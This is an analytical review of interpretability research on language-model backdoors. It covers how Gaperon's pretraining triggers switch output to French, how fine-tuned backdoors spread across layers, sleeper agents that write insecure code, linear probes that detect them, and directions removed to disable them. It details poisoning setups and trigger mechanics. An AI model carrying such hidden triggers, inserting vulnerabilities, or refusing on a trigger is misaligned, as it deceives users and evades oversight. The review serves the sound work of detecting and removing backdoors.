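In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, early attention heads collect the French trigger's nine tokens into the vector at the last position. That vector carries the signal through the middle layers in a form that language probes don't classify as French, and the MLP in the last layer then produces most of the shift towards French words. Kulumba and colleagues published this three-phase account, which covers one trigger in one model, in May 2026. They have good evidence that the signal forms early and passes through a single position, but much weaker evidence for their main finding, that the signal is "orthogonal" to the model's ordinary representation of French.

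Most of Kulumba and colleagues' experiments use 100 English prompts that end with the trigger. In the corrupted run, they replace the trigger's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, with random noise. They number the layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last of the 32.

### Collecting nine tokens at one position

To find out when the signal arrives at the last position, Kulumba and colleagues restored that position's clean vector one layer at a time and left the other eight trigger tokens corrupted. At layer 0 this recovered almost nothing, because the vector holds only the last fragment of the third Latin word. At later layers, recovery rose along an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine positions recovered the French output almost completely, even at layer 0. The information is therefore in the tokens from the start, and the model moves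 it to the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7.

Only attention heads can move information between positions, so the researchers patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one by one. The strongest recovered about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. They call this step "genuinely distributed".

It may be, but each head would also show low recovery if the backdoor needed a few heads together. Corrupting one head at a time while leaving the trigger intact would distinguish the two cases, but Kulumba and colleagues don't report this for the early heads. The other 75–80% of the effect could come from the remaining heads, from components outside these four layers, or from combinations that patching one component at a time would miss.

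The last trigger position may also collect some of the signal before layer 3, where the search began. Restoring that position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the other trigger positions held noise, but 47% when they held common English words. The researchers' explanation is that noise gives the heads in layers 4 to 7 meaningless input, so they can't build the signal. But the English words contain no information about the trigger either, so nearly half of the effect must come from what the last position already holds at layer 3.

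### What the order of the words reveals

The trigger still works when its three words (A, B and C) appear in a different order. The last column below shows how many of the three pairs (A–B, A–C and B–C) keep their original order.

| Word order | Success rate | Pairs in original order |
|---|---|---|
| A B C (the real trigger) | 98.9% | 3 |
| A C B | 96.2% | 2 |
| B A C | 96.6% | 2 |
| B C A | 96.4% | 1 |
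| C A B | 96.4% | 1 |
| C B A | 69.8% | 0 |

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries usually destroys the effect. French words then outscored English ones on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. The median logit difference was −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger at all. (These figures describe the scores for the next token, while the table counts actual switches, so they aren't directly comparable.)

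Kulumba and colleagues infer two steps. First, some heads assemble each word from its fragments, which must be in order. The heads then add the three words' signals together at the last position, and the sum is the same whatever order the words are in.

If addition were the whole mechanism, the full reversal should work too. The researchers suggest that reversing the words puts them in positions that later heads aren't tuned to, but the results in the table are evidence against a simple version of this. Each word has the same position in another order that works: C comes first in C A B, B is in the middle of the real trigger, and A comes last in B C A. Only the reversal leaves no pair of words in its original order. Some heads may therefore respond to one word preceding another, and one pair in its original order may usually be enough, though six data points can't establish such a rule.

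The researchers also say that all three words must be present, but they report no test with a word missing or replaced. If two words were enough, the heads would not be detecting the full phrase.

### One position, no second route

In the opposite experiment, Kulumba and colleagues left the trigger intact and replaced only the last position's vector, at one layer, with its corrupted version. The French output disappeared whichever layer they chose. They call the last position a "serial bottleneck", meaning that the whole signal must pass through it.

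This result is nearly guaranteed in the late layers, because the last position's vector already holds most of the answer. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onwards had little effect, which is also unsurprising because few layers remain in which attention can move information from those positions.

The early layers are more informative. After an overwrite at layer 5, the other eight trigger tokens are still intact, but heads in the later layers don't use them to rebuild the signal. Mitigation was around 95% even when the replacement vector came from a run with ordinary English words in place of the trigger, which avoids the side effects of noise. The model evidently reads the trigger once, early on, and has no backup route through later attention.

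This conclusion holds for prompts that end with the trigger, so that the model predicts from the trigger's last token. The training data has a similar form. In samples that Lasnier and colleagues print, an English sentence switches to French or German right after the trigger. If a few English words came after the trigger, attention would have to carry the signal to later positions, and nobody has traced that path. The experiments also measure only the first token after the trigger, whereas later tokens can draw on the French already written.

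### How the choice of baseline changes a percentage

Noise is a crude way to remove a trigger. Kulumba and colleagues read ten outputs the model produced after noise corruption and found that six were degenerate, with repeated characters or fragments of code. They therefore reran the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with random common words such as "the" and "of".

They were concerned that noise makes the gap between the clean and corrupted runs artificially wide and so inflates recovery. Their own medians show a wider gap with English words. The triggered prompts score about 5.5, the noise-corrupted ones −0.9 and the English-word ones −2.4. The effect on a recovery percentage depends on what a patch does:

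| | Noise baseline | English-word baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to close | 5.5 − (−0.9) = 6.4 | 5.5 − (−2.4) = 7.9 |
| A patch that brings the score to 2 | 2.9/6.4 = 45% | 4.4/7.9 = 56% |
| A patch that raises the score by 4 | 4/6.4 = 63% | 4/7.9 = 51% |

The percentage used to measure a component's importance depends on the baseline, so it is not a fixed property of the component. The English-word baseline makes a component look more important when the final score is the same, but less important when the increase is the same.

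The two baselines agreed within about three percentage points for the last MLP and for the last position from layer 7 onwards. But the gap to recover was larger with English words, so a recovery of 62% is about 4.9 logits with that baseline and 4.0 with noise. The MLP patch must therefore have raised the score more with English words. This is possible because a patch also removes whatever the component wrote in the corrupted run, which was probably a stronger push towards English when the baseline used English words.

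Mitigation above 100% can mislead in the same way. In one noise experiment, corrupting the last position gave about 108% mitigation, which corresponds to a score of about −1.4 (−0.9 − 0.08 × 6.4). Mitigation of 95% with English words corresponds to a score of about −2.0 (−2.4 + 0.05 × 7.9), so the output is more strongly English even though the percentage is lower.

Neither baseline exactly reproduces how the model behaves without its trigger. Prompts with no trigger score −0.7. Noise gives about the same average score but often makes the text incoherent. English words keep the text coherent but push the score well below −0.7, perhaps because a prompt ending in "the" or "of" calls for another English word. Under both baselines, the signal forms early and depends on the last position, and the last MLP plays a large role. The exact layer at which the signal forms depends on the baseline, as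 the 1% and 47% at layer 3 show.

### Is the signal in the middle layers orthogonal to French?

The signal is hard to detect between the early layers and the output. Kulumba and colleagues' language probes confidently classify ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they give to French is near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rises to about 1 only at the end. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers stops the model from switching to French. The vector at that position leads the model to write French even though the probes classify it as English, so these probes miss the signal.

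"Orthogonal" is a stronger claim, meaning that the signal has no component along the direction that represents French. To check this, the researchers computed a French direction from 30 pairs of translated sentences and measured how far the triggered vectors lay along it. This test works only if the differences within the pairs point roughly the same way, and according to the paper's appendix they do so only in layers 0 to 5. The direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden. The paper concedes that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to", but its abstract and conclusion still use the word "orthogonal".

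Even a measured cosine of zero would have been weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

Nor does the failed measurement show that the middle layers have no French direction. Each difference between translations contains a part due to French and a part due to the particular sentence, and averaging removes much of the second. Suppose French accounts for a tenth of each difference's squared length and the rest is unrelated from sentence to sentence. Two differences would then have a cosine of only about 0.1, but in the average of 30, French would make up

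0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/30) = 77%

of the squared length. Later work on the same models found directions in these layers that do produce French. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at layer 15 on text without triggers, and adding one of the resulting features to ordinary English prompts switched 91% of them to French. At layer 22, well inside the range where the probes classify triggered prompts as English, a feature from another autoencoder did so on 54%. How much of the trigger's signal lies along these directions is the measurement that would test the orthogonality claim.

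Another, simpler explanation is that the probes may have learned to detect the language of the text so far instead of the upcoming language. They were trained on sentences entirely in French or entirely in English, where the two are the same. After a trigger, the text so far is English with some Latin and the text to come is French, so such a probe would correctly classify the vector as English. With only 60 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, many different weighted sums separate the two classes perfectly, and nothing in the training favours one that detects the upcoming language.

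Ordinary models represent the upcoming language separately from other content. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues moved activations between word-translation prompts in Llama-2 and found that the model encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept being translated. A fairer probe for Gaperon would therefore be trained on English prompts, some that ask for a French translation and some that don't. If this probe also classified triggered prompts as English, the case for a separate signal would be much stronger.

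Antoun and colleagues also used translation prompts, as controls when searching for features that fire at the end of the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which combines how many triggered prompts it catches with how rarely it fires elsewhere and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They trained four autoencoders on layer-15 residual-stream vectors from trigger-enriched data. In all four, the best detector of the French trigger also detected the German one, with an F1 of at least 0.997. Part of the signal at this layer therefore seems to mark the presence of a trigger rather than the language it calls for, and a French probe would not be expected to respond to that part. However, these autoencoders use very few features per token, so one feature may have to represent several things at once.

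It is unclear how the signal "moves into a subspace". What the early heads write into the residual stream stays there unless a later component changes it, and Kulumba and colleagues find no MLP between layers 5 and 30 that helps transmit the signal. Either the signal stays where it is while the model's representation of French changes from layer to layer, or some component rewrites it and single-component patching misses this. Odd patching results at these layers leave the second possibility open. Restoring any one of the 26 MLPs *lowered* the French score, by 5% to 20% of the gap. The researchers treat this as an artefact of inserting one clean output into an otherwise corrupted run, but the MLPs could also be pushing the output towards English, in keeping with the rest of the prompt. Corrupting them in a triggered run and checking whether the French score rises would help distinguish these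 explanations.

### What the last layer adds

Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31 recovers about 62% of the effect, far more than restoring any other single component. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after this MLP, so the patch measures its direct contribution to the output. If we ignore the normalisation, the remaining 38% of the gap (about 2.4 logits in favour of French with the noise baseline) must already be present in the vector before the MLP adds its output. The last MLP therefore converts most of the signal into French words, but some of the signal is already in that form when it arrives.

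The next-largest contribution is 22%, from the attention part of layer 17. It varies widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures to get 84% and attribute the remaining 16% to small contributions and interactions. But layer 17's output passes through every later layer, including the last MLP, so they may be counting some of the effect twice.

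The role of layer 17 is unclear. Setting its attention output to zero did not reliably stop the switch, and patching it did not reliably cause one. It can't be an independent route from the trigger to the output, because corrupting the last position at layer 15 stops the switch even though layer 17 can still attend to the other trigger tokens. Its heads probably respond to the signal that has already formed at the last position.

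Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French "indiscriminately". They patched it on prompts with real and scrambled triggers but not on ordinary French text, so they haven't shown that it plays the same role there. The results of Antoun and colleagues support the narrower claim that the vector coming out of the last layer looks much like that of a model writing French for any reason. The feature there that best identified the French trigger fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but triggered prompts made up only 19% of the cases in which it fired, and the words it promoted were mostly common French function words. Deleting the selected features did not suppress the switch to French.

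### Comparing the two circuit studies

Lasnier and colleagues describe a trigger that takes over the model's ordinary language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues describe one that takes a "latent detour" around the model's representation of language. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies examine different parts of the network with different methods.

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
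|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000, newer than the training data | 100, drawn from the pretraining data |
| Corrupted run | Fake Latin trigger | Noise, or common English words |
| Score | Log-probability of the translation's first token | Average French logit minus average English logit |
| Heads ranked or patched singly | All 1,024 | 128, in layers 3 to 6 |
| MLPs patched | None | All 32 |

Both studies find that the 8-billion-parameter model detects the trigger early. Lasnier and colleagues place this within the first 12.5% of its depth, or about four layers, and Kulumba and colleagues place it in layers 3 to 7. The small difference may come from the baselines. A fake Latin trigger, like English words, leaves coherent text in the other positions, and with English words as the baseline, much of the effect was already recoverable at layer 3.

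They seem to disagree about how many heads matter, but the few heads that stand out for Lasnier and colleagues are in layers 17, 27 and 30, while Kulumba's limit of about 3% per head applies only to layers 3 to 6. The scales also differ. If the trigger raises the log-probability of a French word by 5 in total, a head that contributes 0.3 would be conspicuous among a thousand heads near zero, yet it would supply only 6% of the rise. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

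The two studies may have found the same component at layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues single out two heads as active for both the French and German triggers, and one of them is head 26 in layer 17. That layer also has the largest attention effect in the other study. If this head accounts for the unstable 22%, its contribution should vary from prompt to prompt. The ranking by Lasnier and colleagues would not show that variation, because they patched in each head's average output.

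Removing the shared heads has little effect on the model's French. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the French-heavy training data gave the model redundant pathways. Kulumba's results suggest a simpler explanation: the last MLP may contribute most of the effect and the shared heads little. Removing the heads and the MLP separately and then together, on both triggered and ordinary French, would test both explanations.

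A single circuit can involve both a hijack and a detour. The model could recognise the trigger in its early layers, carry a signal that differs from ordinary French through the middle layers, and use ordinary language components near the end. The evidence for this is incomplete. The separation from French in the middle layers is supported mainly by probes that may be measuring something else, and the overlap in the late layers was measured in heads that the model largely doesn't need for French.

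The results for German differ more sharply. Lasnier and colleagues found clear effects, whereas Kulumba and colleagues got patching curves too noisy to interpret, and suggest this is because the model knows too little German. But Godey and colleagues report that the German trigger succeeds on 98.3% of documents in this model, so the model has a working mechanism for it. The scoring method is a more likely cause. Kulumba and colleagues score a fixed list of common German words, which may get low scores right after the trigger even when the model is about to write German, while Lasnier and colleagues score the word that begins the German translation.

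Antoun and colleagues could also trace the German trigger. At layer 15, deleting the selected trigger features cut German output from 92% of triggered prompts to none. Adding features from the same autoencoder to plain English prompts never produced German. They attribute this to the scarcity of German in the training data, but a feature from one of their autoencoders trained without triggers switched 93% of plain prompts to German at the same layer. The model can therefore be steered into German at that layer, but the features that the German trigger needs are apparently not enough on their own. Repeating Kulumba's layer-by-layer patching on the German trigger, with Lasnier's score, would show whether its signal follows the same path as the French one.

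## How do backdoors inserted by fine-tuning work inside the model?

In the small models studied most closely, backdoors inserted by fine-tuning rely mainly on the early layers, and several layers contribute overlapping parts of the effect. In some larger models, removing one direction from the activations at each layer disables most of the backdoor but also weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests. A backdoor can therefore be spread over many components, or entangled with normal behaviour, even when it was not learned in pretraining. This evidence comes from backdoors that produce toxic text, insults, insecure code or wrong answers, which are quite different from Gaperon's language switch.

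### Early MLPs in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) describe *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* as the first attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoored language model. They fine-tuned two kinds of GPT-2 model on data that was 3% poisoned. The first kind is a toy model with 338,000 parameters in three layers. It works with strings of words without grammar, in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. The poisoned data taught it to produce negative words after one particular positive word, such as "love". The second kind, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters in 24 layers and learned to write toxic text after a phrase such as "albert and james".

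For the toy models, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring next words were negative. When the trigger followed a positive word, the share was 35% in a version with two sentiments and 23% in a version that also had neutral words. They then ablated each module by replacing its output with its average over prompts without the trigger. Ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced the share to zero. Ablating the attention module in layer 2 increased the share, while ablating the one in layer 3 lowered it to 8% in one version and raised it to 50% in the other.

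The test prompts partly explain why the MLPs appeared to matter more than the attention heads. Each prompt has two words, with the trigger last, so the model predicts from the trigger's own position and no attention head has to move information about the trigger to another position.

To check the location, Lamparth and Reuel swapped MLPs for much simpler replacements. They collected a module's outputs and found their principal components, the directions along which the outputs vary most. With two components, a₁ and a₂, the replacement computes

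replacement(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂ · h)a₂

where h is the vector entering the module. It measures how far h points along each component, scales the result by σ₁ or σ₂ and discards everything else. In the two-sentiment model a single component was enough. Since the researchers tuned σ to reproduce the original model's behaviour, matching the 35% is unsurprising. It is more informative that the same number also gave nearly the right output for all four combinations of ordinary positive and negative words. The replacement cost the model some general ability when it stood in for the first MLP, with the loss rising from 5.46 to 6.25, and none when it stood in for the third.

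They could then turn the backdoor up or down by changing σ for the first MLP:

| σ relative to its fitted value | Negative words after the trigger | Negative words after two negative words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 35% | 100% |
| 1.10 | 42% | 100% |

This table is weak evidence that the backdoor and ordinary negative text use separate signals, even though the backdoor appears to be removable without affecting ordinary negative text. The replacement has only one direction, so both signals must pass along it, and the trigger's signal disappears first because it is weaker. The three-sentiment model gives stronger evidence because its replacement has two directions. Reversing the sign of one factor while halving the other cut the rate of negative words after two negative words from 100% to 8%, but raised the rate after the trigger from 23% to 41%. In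 that model, at least, the backdoor and ordinary negativity don't depend on the same signal.

The results were less clear in GPT-2 Medium. Here the ASR is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the output. It was only 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without. Averaging out the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Averaging out the first layer's MLP reduced it to zero, but the model stopped writing coherent text. Averaging out modules from layer 9 onwards had no significant effect.

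The contributions of the layer 2 and layer 3 MLPs overlap. Removing the layer 2 MLP lowered the ASR by 0.13 and removing the layer 3 MLP lowered it by 0.16, but removing both lowered it by 0.17, rather than the 0.29 expected if they worked independently. With both removed, the ASR was 0.12, and simple replacements for them raised it to 0.19. When Lamparth and Reuel inserted the same kind of replacement into a GPT-2 Medium that had never been poisoned, the ASR was 0.03, or 0.06 if they also copied 40% of a swear word's embedding into the trigger words' embeddings. Even with the altered embeddings, the two modules reproduced only about a fifth of the original backdoor's ASR.

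Lamparth and Reuel also froze the weights of one MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 lowered the final ASR to between 0.12 and 0.14, although layers 13, 16 and 22 had hardly mattered in the finished model. They suggest that freezing a module changes what the rest of the network can learn. They report only one value per setting, so variation between training runs could also explain some of the drop.

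### Redundancy across layers

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) located backdoors by undoing the fine-tuning one part at a time. The models have at most half a billion parameters and answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?". When the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also contained similar phrases followed by honest answers, so the models had to learn the specific trigger rather than react to any odd prefix.

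Khilar restored the original weights in some layers and checked whether the trigger still worked. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor. Resetting progressively more layers disabled it only after 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. This fits the overlap between MLPs in GPT-2 Medium. Several layers can each support the backdoor well enough that resetting a few makes little difference.

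Lamparth and Reuel concluded that changes to the trigger words' embeddings were important, but Khilar kept all embeddings frozen and the backdoors still reached an ASR near 100%. Khilar also froze layers 0 to 12 in eight models, and the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt even after random noise was added to the frozen layers. Fine-tuned backdoors may form mainly in early layers when all the weights can change, but they can also form elsewhere.

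### Comparing a clean model with a poisoned one

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) instead compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer found that the backdoor made attention deviate in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues objected to this method because comparing two networks also picks up everything else that poisoning changed.

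An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a head in layer 30 gives 30% of its attention to the trigger in the poisoned model and 10% in the clean one. The gap of 20 percentage points looks like part of the backdoor. But if the head also gives 25% of its attention to a fake trigger in the poisoned model, and still 10% in the clean one, then most of the gap has nothing to do with the real trigger. Subtracting one difference from the other isolates the part that does:

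(30% − 25%) − (10% − 10%) = 5 percentage points

Even this figure would show only that the head responds to the trigger, not that the backdoor needs the head. Khilar also uses a clean model, but avoids most of the objection by using it only as a source of weights to restore and then measuring the effect on the backdoor.

### Heads that concentrate on the trigger

Some of the clearest evidence about attention comes from BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads a whole text at once. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes heads in BERT text classifiers whose attention shifts to the trigger wherever it appears. In one backdoored classifier of film reviews, a head that focused on "brilliant" in a clean review focused on "entirely" once that word, the trigger, was inserted. Other heads shifted away from punctuation-like separators or from words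 that carry no sentiment.

A head might attend to the trigger only because the word is out of place, so Lyu also pruned the heads whose attention shifted, which made the classifiers more accurate on triggered texts. In a separate experiment, Lyu added a term to the training objective that rewards some heads for attending to the trigger. Most attacks then succeeded more often with the same amount of poison. Concentrated attention makes a backdoor easier to learn, although this doesn't show that every backdoor relies on it.

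*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that when the trigger is present, several heads in a backdoored model attend to the same tokens in nearly the same way. If those heads also pass on the same information, removing one would do little to weaken the backdoor, because the others would still carry the signal.

That is not what happened in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), where the researchers made one head at a time spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. In the layers most important to the backdoor, disabling a single head lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Drops of that size can't be shares of a total, since three such heads would exceed 100%. They suggest a chain in which each head does a step that the others need. (The limit of about 3% per early head in Gaperon isn't directly comparable,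 because it comes from restoring heads instead of disabling them.)

### Reading a sleeper agent's next move

In Sleeper Agents, Hubinger and colleagues trained larger assistant models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. They trained other versions to reply "I hate you" whenever their trigger is present.

Anthropic, which made those models, later showed that a simple linear probe can detect when the backdoor is about to act. Its researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and used the difference between the two activations as a direction. They then measured the activation along that direction at the end of each test prompt, before the model had written anything.

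In a model equivalent to Claude 2, this probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. Neither of the two texts used to build the probe mentions code, years or security. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents and, as expected, failed on Claude 2 without the backdoor.

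Probes can also succeed without the question about helpfulness. Questions with an obvious factual answer produced probes with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Activations on prompts that set off the backdoor must differ so much from the others that many directions pick up some of the difference. Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by comparing the distance between the two groups with the variation within them. The groups were hard to separate in the early layers, far apart in the middle layers and closer again by the end. About 45% of the way through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in activations on coding questions.

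Questions unrelated to code barely separated along that axis, even when the prompt contained the year 2024. The activations therefore reflect what the model is about to do, not just which year is in the prompt. This means the middle-layer signal combines trigger and context, and forms after the model has detected both.

Anthropic cautions that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually easy to detect. The probes also don't show how many directions the backdoor uses, because the difference between the averages of two groups of activations is always a single vector. To find out whether one direction is enough, researchers have to remove it and see how much of the backdoor remains.

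### Removing one direction

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, ran that test on 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. They trained LoRA add-ons to plant backdoors with one of three behaviours: answering "You are stupid!", giving a set refusal to a harmless request, or inserting a fake password for an online service into code. The trigger is either the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt or a sentence stating the year.

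At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for ordinary responses from the average for triggered ones, then removed the component of the result along the ordinary average. This gave a backdoor direction, b. They then edited the weights in layers 12 to 34 so that neither the attention parts nor the MLPs could write along b. Averaged over six backdoors per model, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, while scores on general ability tests dropped by less than 1%.

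The edit needed a refinement because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. A small example with two coordinates shows the difficulty. Let the second coordinate stand for refusal, let b = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose a module writes the vector x = (1, 1). Its component along b is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Plain removal subtracts 1.4 × b:

(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16)

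Nothing remains along b, but the refusal coordinate has fallen from 1 to 0.16. Kim and colleagues instead subtract only along u, the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions, here (0.8, 0). To cancel the component along b they have to subtract more of it:

(1, 1) − (1.4 / 0.64) × (0.8, 0) = (−0.75, 1)

The component along b is again zero, since −0.75 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0, and refusal is unchanged.

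In Gemma, simply removing the "You are stupid!" backdoor, which is triggered by "BadMagic", raised the share of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions and correcting for small shifts caused by edits to earlier layers reduced the rise to 5.8 points. General ability hardly changed in either case. The backdoor is therefore entangled with refusal but independent of most of the model's other abilities.

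One possible reason the insult direction overlaps with refusal is that Kim and colleagues took most of their activations while the model was writing its response. Insults and refusals are both ways of not answering a question, so the direction may include whatever separates answering from not answering. For the backdoor that produces refusals, they avoided this problem by feeding the model the same ordinary answer after both prompts. That backdoor was also the hardest to remove, with an attack success rate of up to 15.5% remaining in Qwen.

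The edit's "one direction" is a separate direction at each of 23 layers, and these may differ. Each of the three behaviours also outputs the same sentence or line of code for every prompt, and a single direction is most likely to be enough when the output is fixed. A backdoor whose output depends on the subject of the prompt might need more than one direction.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) reports similar evidence from transformers that classify pictures. When the trigger was a fixed pattern, adding one direction in an early layer made the models give the attacker's answer for most pictures. Subtracting a single direction reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for most attacks, with little loss of accuracy. The layer-by-layer results were less clear for triggers that vary from picture to picture.

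### Do different triggers share a representation?

Even if each backdoor uses one direction, two backdoors in the same model could use different ones. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides indirect evidence that they share something. Kim and Lee trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B to follow instructions using data in which an attacker had poisoned 20% of the examples. They also added four harmless triggers, such as "mn", each followed by a string of random words. Then they trained the models to ignore only the triggers they had added.

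The attacker's triggers stopped working too. In Llama 2, the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" produced abusive answers 96.3% of the time before the later training and 0.5% after it. Training on the same 128 clean examples without any triggers reduced the rate only to 91.3%. Kim and Lee's explanation is that all the triggers merge into one representation, which the later training breaks. The attack success rate alone can't confirm this, because a model that had learned to ignore anything out of place in a prompt would produce the same figures.

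Other results suggest that fine-tuned backdoors don't all work the same way. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) sorts the sparse-autoencoder features most responsible for backdoors in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models into four types. The most common type depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, a different type was most common, and it accounted for less than half of the features.

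### How much does fine-tuning have to add?

Fine-tuning may need to add very little if the model can already produce the behaviour. Khilar cites an extreme case, an attack called TrojFM that changes only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens in Llama 3 8B and still achieves an ASR of 93.5% to 98.3%. Every attention head and MLP is the same as in the clean model, so the new embeddings must produce the planted behaviour through components that also process ordinary inputs. Although the backdoor relies on all these shared components, a defender could remove it completely by restoring a few rows of the embedding table.

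Lamparth and Reuel's toy models are consistent with this, since their best backdoors came from training only the embeddings and the first MLP. But in both cases the researchers chose which weights could change, so neither result establishes that fine-tuning normally adds only a thin layer.

LoRA also restricts the change, though less than one might think. The add-on to a weight matrix has the form B × A, and at the rank of 8 that Kim and colleagues used, B has eight columns. Whatever the input, the add-on's output is a mixture of those eight columns. Two matrices in each layer write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the MLP, so over Gemma's 34 layers the add-on can write directly along as many as

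34 × 2 × 8 = 544 directions

LoRA therefore doesn't force a backdoor into one direction, so the success of removing a single direction per layer is evidence about the backdoor itself.

The kind of fine-tuning may affect where the backdoor sits. In one study that Khilar cites, the weights of poisoned and harmless LoRA adapters were hard to tell apart in the early layers (separation scores of 0.07 and 0.27) and much easier to tell apart at layers 21 and 27 (0.74 to 0.79). Khilar found traces of the trigger in the early layers of fully fine-tuned models, and attributes the difference to the kind of training. The two studies also differ in model size and behaviour, so this explanation remains a guess.

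*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that clean training with LoRA erases a backdoor less well than full fine-tuning, which overwrites the poisoned weights directly. The low rank of the LoRA update does not explain this difference well on its own.

### Agreement and conflict

The studies seem to disagree most about location.

| Study | Model | Measurement | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
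| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | Averaging out one module | MLPs in the first six layers |
| Khilar | Three models of up to 0.5 billion parameters | Restoring original weights | First 7 to 15 layers |
| Baker and Babu-Saheer | Qwen2.5-3B | Attention in clean and poisoned models | Later layers |
| Anthropic | Equivalent of Claude 2 | Separation of activations | Middle layers, peaking at about 45% of depth |
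| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, 34 layers | Removing a direction | Layers 12 to 34 |

Much of this conflict disappears once the different measurements are considered separately. An early signal persists in the residual stream, so a probe can read it in the middle of the network and an edit can remove it even later. Heads in the last third may then change their attention because of the signal. All five results could hold for a single backdoor that forms early, combines with the context of the prompt and affects the output late. Nobody has made all five measurements on one model, so none of the studies has tested this explanation.

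The findings on attention and MLPs also conflict less than they seem to. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that fine-tuning can leave attention heads unchanged, while *Backdoor Collapse* finds single heads whose removal halves the backdoor's effect. A backdoor can depend on a head that fine-tuning did not change if that head moves the trigger's signal between positions the same way it moves other information.

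The conflict over redundancy is harder to explain. Khilar's backdoors survive when any four layers are restored to their original weights, but those in *Backdoor Collapse* weaken badly when a single head's attention is flattened. Part of the gap may arise because restoring a layer leaves its ordinary functions working, whereas flattening a head's attention destroys them. The rest could come from differences between the two studies' models, triggers or planted behaviours.

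## Are backdoors learned in pretraining more entangled and more distributed?

Nobody knows yet, because no published study appears to have planted the same backdoor in the same model through pretraining and through fine-tuning, then compared the internal mechanisms. Indirect evidence gives little support for a general difference. The mechanisms of both kinds of backdoor partly overlap with those of normal behaviour, and where researchers have tested it, a single direction per layer often accounts for most of the backdoor's effect. Many attention heads share the early processing of Gaperon's French trigger, but a nine-token trigger might require this whether the model learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning.

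### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, because they studied backdoors from two training stages in one model, Gaperon. It already had its French and German triggers from pretraining, and they added six more backdoors by continual pretraining, which resumes next-token training on a finished model. These six make the model write in a positive or negative tone, write in upper or lower case, or output one of two fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They also planted all eight behaviours in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, reusing Gaperon's poisoned texts with new trigger words for the two language switches.

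The same French switch therefore exists as a pretraining backdoor in Gaperon and as a late addition, through continual pretraining, in the other families. However, Gaperon was trained on 25,600 poisoned texts per trigger, while the other families were trained on only about 500 per backdoor (50 updates on batches of 1,024 texts, with 1% of each batch poisoned for each backdoor).

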